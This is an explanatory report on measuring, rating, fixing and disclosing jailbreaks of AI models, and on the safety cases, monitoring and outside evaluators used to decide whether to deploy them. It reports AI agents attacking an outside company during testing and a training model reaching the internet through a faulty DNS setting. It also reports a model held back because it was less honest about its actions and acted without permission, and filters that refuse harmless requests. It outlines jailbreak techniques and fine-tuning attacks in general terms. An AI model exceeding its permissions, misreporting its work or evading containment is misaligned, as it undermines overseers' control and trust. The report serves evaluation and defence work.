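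*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also uses the model's internal activations. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Counting only universal jailbreaks, this result puts an upper bound of about one per 570 hours on the rate at which they are found. The bound is loose because the red teamers spent less time than in the first bounty, so the bounty hours can't establish that the new system is better, though it may well be.

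Hours in a bounty aren't comparable with AISI's hours either. A bounty adds up the time of hundreds of people, many of whom may repeat one another's failed ideas, while AISI's testers have broken many models before. A better tool can also make the earlier hours irrelevant. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies and colleagues presented an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. The attack triggers many alarms during its search, so a developer is more likely to stop it by monitoring an account's requests together than by checking each one separately. Neither query price nor working time measures this risk of detection.

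### Gray Swan's hazard tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports failure rates instead of costs. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and takes many of its attacks from public competitions. The tracker's two benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards.

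| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, 50 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

The last column is calculated from Gray Swan's rates as 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. It is probably wrong as a forecast because the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they aren't. A request that has failed 49 times is likely to be a difficult one, which would make the column too high, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal, which would make it too low. iAfrica, reporting on the launch, notes that the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

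In Gray Swan's competition figures, success is concentrated among a minority of attackers. One tally counts 4,508 red teamers, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Many of those who broke nothing may have given up early, but skill, choice of target and reuse of successful attacks probably also matter. The 2.8% average is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate for either a beginner or a person who already has a working attack.

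For prompt injection, the tracker reports the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. According to iAfrica, this was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a ratio of 41. If the attacks were independent, the success rates for a single attack would be about 0.16% and 17%, a ratio of more than 100. Two testers with the same data could therefore report very different gaps between the models, depending on the number of attacks they count. A curve of the success rate after 1, 15, 100 and 1,000 attempts would avoid this and let a company find the risk for the number of attempts its own monitoring allows.

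## Rating a flaw, fixing it and testing again

A failure rate helps a company choose between models. It is less useful to a developer who has just received a report of one working jailbreak and has to decide how urgent it is and what to change. Software companies have an established routine for handling reports of security flaws, but most of its steps depend on someone being able to say exactly what is wrong.

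### The routine for a software flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the program's maintainers. Once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw, they or another authorised body give it a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The vLLM flaw, for example, is CVE-2026-22778, and anyone who runs vLLM can use that number to look up which versions are affected.

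The flaw then gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, which many organisations still use alongside version 4.0, the score of a flaw whose effects stay within one component is

score = 6.42 · [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 · V · X · P · U,

rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10. C, I and A are the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four factors are larger if the attacker can work over a network, under ordinary conditions, without an account and without any action by a victim. A flaw that meets all four conditions and hands over the whole server scores 5.87 + 3.89, or 9.8, which is critical. An equally easy flaw that only leaks a little data scores 1.41 + 3.89, or 5.3, which is medium. If there is no damage at all, the score is 0 however easy the attack is.

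The maintainers then write a patch, repeat the attack, run their regression tests and publish the number of the repaired version.

### One flaw or several

CVE usually gives two flaws separate numbers if a programmer could fix one without fixing the other. The H.264 flaw in FFmpeg counts as one flaw, although a vast number of video files can trigger it, because one change to the slice table stops them all from doing so.

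CVE's rule gives odd results for jailbreaks, because the number of flaws depends on which fix the developer chooses. Suppose one prompt asks a model to play a hacker in a novel, and another makes the same request in Hindi. Both use the same trick, but further training on English examples may stop only the English version, so they would count as two flaws. A prompt that hides the request in a cipher has little in common with the English one, but a filter that checks the model's answers may stop both, so those two would count as one flaw.

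*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, all of them combinations of a few dozen published techniques. A developer could call this 448 flaws, a few dozen, or one missing layer of filtering. The smallest count is probably the most useful for deciding what to repair, while the largest is the number of attacks to rerun afterwards.

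Developers may also be unsure whether the fault lies in the model, a filter or their own policy. They can partly find out by repeating the attack with the filters switched off. If the model refuses, the filters weren't needed for that prompt. If it complies, its refusal training has failed, and if the answer also gets through with the filters on, the filters have failed too.

Whether a behaviour is a flaw depends on policy. NVISO gave the example of a chatbot that failed by revealing its instructions to a user. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent this with Claude, because it publishes those instructions itself. Examining the two models would not show that the same behaviour is a flaw in one product and harmless in the other.

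### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It is taking comments on the framework until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

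The framework has four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The last two columns of the table show the scores for two invented jailbreaks. Jailbreak A is a role-play prompt from a public forum that gets a model to write a password-guessing script, which free tools already provide. Jailbreak B took specialists weeks and a large computing budget to find. It makes a model discover unknown vulnerabilities and write malware almost as well as if it had no safeguards, but a skilled user has to guide it.

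| | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer it | A novice can run it with little effort | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |
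| Sum | | | 7 | 7 |

According to Tom's Hardware, the framework adds severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. Jailbreak A therefore gets the lowest rating although anyone can use it, and B must be rated higher although hardly anyone could find it, whereas a plain sum would rank the two equally. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the cut-offs between the ratings, so it is unclear whether B would count as high or critical. A jailbreak with zero capability gain still needs attention, but ordinary policies and security ratings are enough to deal with it.

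CVSS also gives a score of zero when a flaw does no damage. But it can rate a small leak as medium if the attack is easy, which the Forum's ceiling is meant to prevent.

The two systems measure different kinds of harm. CVSS scores damage to the flawed system itself. A jailbreak leaves the model intact, and the victims are whoever the attacker goes on to target, so the Forum scores what the attacker gains, which depends on what else is available. Anthropic's similar draft scale from July 2026 gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that has always had a CVSS score of 10. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

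A jailbreak's rating can also rise. If somebody posts B's prompt online, B's discovery score goes from 0 to 3, and a program that automates the guidance would raise its deployment score. A developer who rated B in November would then have to rate it again.

In Anthropic's draft, the sum of the scores is only a floor. Reviewers may raise the result, for example when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, but they may not lower it. A rival score from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, leaves capability gain out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses

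score = 10 × (0.25 · vendors + 0.15 · models + 0.3 · subjects + 0.3 · fidelity),

where the first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the technique works, and the last is the average quality of the answers. A technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95. This would help somebody who has to decide how many companies to warn, which the Forum's four scores don't measure.

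None of these scales accounts for what a particular customer has connected to the model. Business Standard reports Microsoft's view that severity should depend on consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than on the jailbreak technique alone. CVSS lets a system's owner adjust the base score for local conditions, and a company whose agent can read customer records would need a similar adjustment.

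### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute arose over how severe one jailbreak was. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while trusted organisations had access to Mythos 5, a version without the safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that on 12 June it received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

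The letter gave no details of the security concern. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* says the order reportedly followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did.

In the Forum's terms, Anthropic was claiming a capability gain of 0 and a small scope. The government's order makes sense only if it believed the gain was much larger, but its letter contained no reasoning that anyone could check. Someone could have tested the disagreement by giving the jailbroken Fable 5 and several other public models the same programs to search, with the same budget, and having experts confirm the results. If Fable 5 had found 50 vulnerabilities and the other models 48 of the same ones, Anthropic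 would have been nearly right, though the two that only Fable 5 found might have been the most dangerous.

The comparison with other models is decisive under Anthropic's published policy because the filters are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Searches that other models can already do belong to a lower-risk category, much of which Anthropic allows. A jailbreak that unlocked only those searches would have bypassed a filter but produced little that the policy is meant to prevent.

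On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The company said it had worked with the government on a system that detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Lutnick reportedly says that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

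Anthropic published its draft severity scale after this and asked for a framework that the whole industry could share. With such a scale, both sides would have known what to argue about, but they wouldn't have settled the matter because they disagreed about capability gain, which limits all the other scores.

### Fixes that are too narrow or too broad

A developer can respond to a jailbreak by training the model further, changing a filter, or restricting what the model may do and for whom. After training or filtering against one attack, the number of similar attacks that still work depends on the method. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model generate many variations, and trained an input filter on them. The best version cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks like the examples and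 more than 15-fold for attacks that differed from them.

If an attack used to work half the time, cutting its success rate by a factor of 240 leaves it working 0.2% of the time, and a factor of 15 leaves 3.3%. An attacker with 50 independent tries would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and 82% in the second. The experiment also used attacks that hadn't adapted to the new filter, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Still, the experiment supports a claim by AI Frontiers, which disputes Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A developer can quickly block much, but not all, of a family of attacks.

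A filter can also catch more attacks by blocking anything that looks remotely similar to one. Anthropic calls this extra area a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that it would block more harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, a larger margin can block many harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests. A stricter filter that catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5% will block about 50,000, which is about 4,400 more for each additional harmful request it stops. This may be worth it for weapons, but probably isn't for minor offences.

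Testers can measure wrongful refusals by including harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark with more than 1,000 expert-written attack prompts, pairs each one with a harmless prompt and reports separate scores for risk and wrongful refusals. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones in a single score. A combined score makes models easier to rank, but of two models with the same score, one may answer too many harmful requests and the other may refuse too many harmless ones. A developer checking a fix therefore needs both separate scores.

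Training can also change behaviour far from the training examples, as it did in *Emergent Misalignment*. In February 2026, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on a single prompt weakened the safeguards of 15 open models. The prompt asked for a fake news article that could cause panic, and the training rewarded answers that complied. The models also became more willing to help with kinds of harm that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

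That experiment was an attack, so it doesn't show that a developer's repairs have the same effect. Still, companies that fine-tune an open model for their own product should test its safeguards again, even if their training examples have nothing to do with safety.

### Running the tests again

To check a fix, the tester first repeats the reported jailbreak. If it used to work on 20% of tries, one refusal is little evidence that the fix worked. It takes 14 refusals in a row to make the old rate implausible, since at that rate they would occur only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). The tester should then try paraphrases, translations, the same technique with other requests, and the same request with other techniques. If only the original prompt has stopped working, the fix hasn't removed the underlying weakness.

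The developer also has to rerun all the other tests, including those that seem unrelated to the fix. This takes far more runs than for ordinary software, where a newly failing test shows that the program has changed. With a model, the measured failure rate can rise from 2% to 3% by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, a tester needs about 3,800 tests on each version. If the tester compares 100 categories of harm at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to have changed even if none has. The tester therefore has to confirm any apparent change with fresh prompts before reporting it.

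MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* recommends a cycle of setting targets, making changes and verifying them with follow-up tests. The follow-up tests should use prompts the developer hasn't trained on, because otherwise the score could improve without any gain in security. Gray Swan runs its private benchmarks on each new release.

Outside testers may not know when to retest a hosted model, because its developer can change the weights, a filter or the standing instructions and keep the same name. Anthropic says that Fable 5's filters might change in response to feedback. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same sensitive questions. The share that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, while the share for GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%, so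 a tester could not have inferred the change in one model from the change in the other.

A test report should therefore give the exact model version, if the developer provides one, and the date of the test. Customers can also run a small fixed set of prompts every day and repeat the whole suite when the results shift. The daily prompts will catch large changes but miss one that affects only requests outside the set.

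### Reporting a flaw from outside

An outsider who finds a software flaw can report it to CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has taken reports since 1988. It informs every affected company and agrees on a period of silence, after which the finder may publish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) contains three proposals for bringing the handling of AI flaws up to this level. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A shared service would pass each report to all the companies it concerns, since one jailbreak may work on many models.

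Developers had adopted only part of this by August 2026, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both required an application and a confidentiality agreement that could prevent a researcher from warning a second company. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes. One of the article's two writers had sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, including instructions for a chemical weapon, and had received only an automated reply. The other runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Both writers therefore have a stake in better reporting channels, but the programme rules they quote are public.

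Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it opened after the suspension, is much closer to software practice. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports on AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

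Publishing a jailbreak is harder to arrange than publishing a software flaw. Software flaws are normally kept secret until users can install a patch, but a jailbreak may never have a complete fix, and publishing it makes it as easy as possible to find. AI Frontiers suggests keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay. It also recommends that an independent body grade reports, because a developer that has advertised its model's resistance has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. The Forum's framework includes a scale that such a body could use for cyberattacks, but not one for biological or chemical weapons.

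## From test results to a decision to deploy

A developer who has fixed every reported flaw still has to decide whether the model is secure enough to release. One working jailbreak proves that a flaw exists, but no test can prove that a model is secure enough, because that claim also covers attacks nobody has tried. The decision also depends on who is likely to attack, how long they will keep trying and how much harm the developer will accept, so the developer needs an argument as well as test results.

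### The parts of a safety case

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write the argument for deploying a system as an assurance case, or safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so someone first has to specify how much risk is acceptable.

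For example, a company might have an email agent that can read private files. The claim might be that the agent never sends a private file to an outsider. The argument is that all outgoing mail passes through one function, which blocks such files. The evidence is a proof about that function's code and 10,000 test runs without a leak. A defeater is a doubt that would break the argument if true, such as that the agent could put the file's contents into a web search. The company then has to block that route, show that it doesn't exist, or narrow the claim to email.

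*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, developers argue that the model couldn't help an attacker much even without safeguards. In a control case, they accept that it could, and argue that the safeguards keep the risk low. Developers need control cases more often as models improve.

### A worked example for misuse

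The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about how well they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies these steps to a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer argues in three stages that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold T.

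1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Paid red teamers try to get the answers, and the developer records how much time they spend evading the safeguards. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time.
2. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it.
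3. The developer combines the two into an expected yearly harm,

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time people will invest. The safeguards enter through p. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

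In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later.

Suppose a novice makes five requests a day to the unprotected assistant and has a 10% chance of success after 300 requests, or 60 days. If the red team needed 40 extra days for the same 300 requests with the protected assistant, the novice would need 100 days to reach a 10% chance. If 20 people a year would persist for 60 days but only five for 100, the expected number of successes falls from 2 a year to 0.5, counting only those who persist that long. If 0.1 successes a year would have occurred without the assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.4 a year. The developer multiplies this by the damage per success and compares the result with T.

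The 40 days can disappear as soon as somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The developer keeps the red team working after release and has it search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. The developer also promises to correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk approach T, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need a long time to use the answers. A one-month response is fast enough if the developer notices the jailbreak within the first two months.

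Developers may have less time than this with real models. The AI Security Institute's testers needed about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one recent model. In the example, an attacker with their skill would lose about one working day instead of 40, because the same jailbreak would work for all 300 requests. Account bans and rapid patching would have to provide the rest of the delay.

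### The weakest step

The weakest step is converting red-team hours into expected harm, because nobody can observe how many people would try to misuse the model in a year or how soon they would give up. By comparison, other people can repeat the red-team exercise, and the developer can practise its emergency response. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts for the unobservable numbers, and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage could each be wrong by a factor of three, the estimate of expected harm could be 27 times too high or too low.

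A developer can choose pessimistic numbers, though Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism produces false alarms. Their simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how often people try, which looks optimistic because a widely shared jailbreak could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have bothered.

The approach also depends on harm happening slowly. If an attacker can do serious damage within days using a few answers, a month is far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases unresolved.

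### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that is about to release a model, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during internal testing, before any decision about release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes the rigour of aviation hard to match. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

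The documentation should explain how the developer avoids rewarding bad behaviour in training, contains the model and monitors it. Bu describes the review of this case in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then read the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

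OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers more than training. A model now needs a safety review before OpenAI's staff use it for practical work, and another before public release.

By then OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission. This decision was easier than the one in Clymer and colleagues' example, because a developer can reject a model for being worse than its predecessor without estimating how much harm either would cause.

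### Objections and replies

The developer writes the case and also wants to release the model. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the July attack, two employees told top executives that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release schedule. OpenAI says it takes all security concerns seriously. A dissent report would have forced somebody to answer the warning in writing. But the leaders who hold the vetoes work to the same schedule, so outside review is a better safeguard, as long as the developer can't pick a friendly reviewer or edit the findings.

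Weak evidence can also look rigorous once it has a number and a place in a diagram. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the case had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. In Clymer and colleagues' outline, at least six pieces of evidence are expert judgements. If a case needs ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%.

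A written case for deployment shows critics which claims to challenge. For example, the 2025 outline relies partly on evidence that language models don't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Models have since become better at recognising tests, so a reviewer today should ask for new evidence on that point. When developers report only a table of success rates, they rely on the same assumption, but the assumption is left unstated.

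The hardest objection to answer is that a safety case can't cover behaviour its writers didn't foresee. A safety case for OpenAI's July tests might have argued that each agent worked alone in a sandbox, and so would not have covered the messages the agents sent one another. Containment is a partial answer, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will attempt. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But containment can also have unforeseen gaps. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its network restrictions, a model in training got limited internet access through a faulty DNS setting.

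### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that outsiders who can only send prompts can't audit a model properly. It also considers partial ("grey-box") access, full ("white-box") access, and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

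| Access | What it adds | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers only | Jailbreaks, and success rates for the attacks tried | Stronger attacks, and backdoors with unknown triggers |
| Partial, such as token probabilities or filters switched off | Estimates of very rare answers, and which safeguard stopped an attack | Causes inside the network |
| Weights and activations | Gradient attacks, probes, further training, suppressing the recognition of tests | Well-hidden backdoors, and whether customers get the same system |
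| Documents, data, logs and staff | Whether the tests were sensible and the developer kept to its procedures | Whatever nobody recorded |

A jailbreak found with prompts alone is as conclusive as one found with access to the weights. Access matters most when testers find nothing, because that result is more trustworthy if they have tried stronger methods. In a blind audit of a model with a hidden aim, the only team that failed to find that aim was the one limited to prompts.

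Developers object that giving auditors wider access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through controlled interfaces, and developers have begun to try this.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported the first result on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on a lower tier, such as the biosecurity organisation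 SecureBio, do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Without seeing the architecture, METR could miss risks that come from it. In The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, three safety researchers OpenAI fired say they had warned that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

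Six people also can't read everything. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station in large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams. Regulators also assign the inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

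*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months to check four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. A safety case needs claims of this kind. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internals.

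Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The projects are brief, the evaluators can't use OpenAI's internal chat system, and nobody checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

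### What the rules ask for

Current rules mostly call for testing but let developers choose the method. The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including generative ones. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards. The ninth of its 13 principles is "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". A separate specification gives guidance on checking whether a system conforms.

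The scope and phases closely match those of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The British code calls for developers to test every model they release, as part of a security assessment, and recommends independent testers. It sets no maximum attack success rate.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific about methods. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, such as red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Each developer still sets its own limits for acceptable risk and has to justify them.

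California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU code.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

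OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed a stricter rule, under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability (reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

A set of attacks prescribed by law would soon be out of date, but a developer that is free to choose its own test may pick an easy one. A rule could avoid both problems by requiring developers to publish which attacks they allowed, the number of tries, the judge's error rates and what access outsiders had.

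### Testing after release

A developer can also release a model gradually and keep testing it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends staged release and independent audits. It also says developers should set limits on acceptable risk and check them before each major stage.

Early users provide good evidence about accidents. If 1,000 of them hold 100,000 conversations without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.003% for conversations like theirs. At ten million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 300 serious failures. Early users provide little evidence about attackers, especially if the developer has vetted them. Bounties provide some of that evidence by paying people to attack the model.

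Monitoring can catch failures that earlier tests missed, but this helps only if somebody reacts in time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's system for monitoring internal training and tests, which adds about 20% to their computing cost. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the activity. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. If every step takes as long as the targets allow, a run could continue for about an hour after the concern arises.

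In Clymer and colleagues' example, a novice needs months, so an hour is short by comparison, and monitoring can reasonably replace some of the confidence otherwise needed before release. But an agent can send out a private file or attack another company's server in seconds, and stopping it afterwards doesn't undo the damage. For such actions, the developer needs limits on the agent's permissions that work before anyone notices a problem.

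Monitoring works only while the model runs on servers the developer controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately and train its refusals away, and the developer can't recall the copies. The safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to be convincing before release, and it can't rely on filters, account bans or a fast response to misuse.
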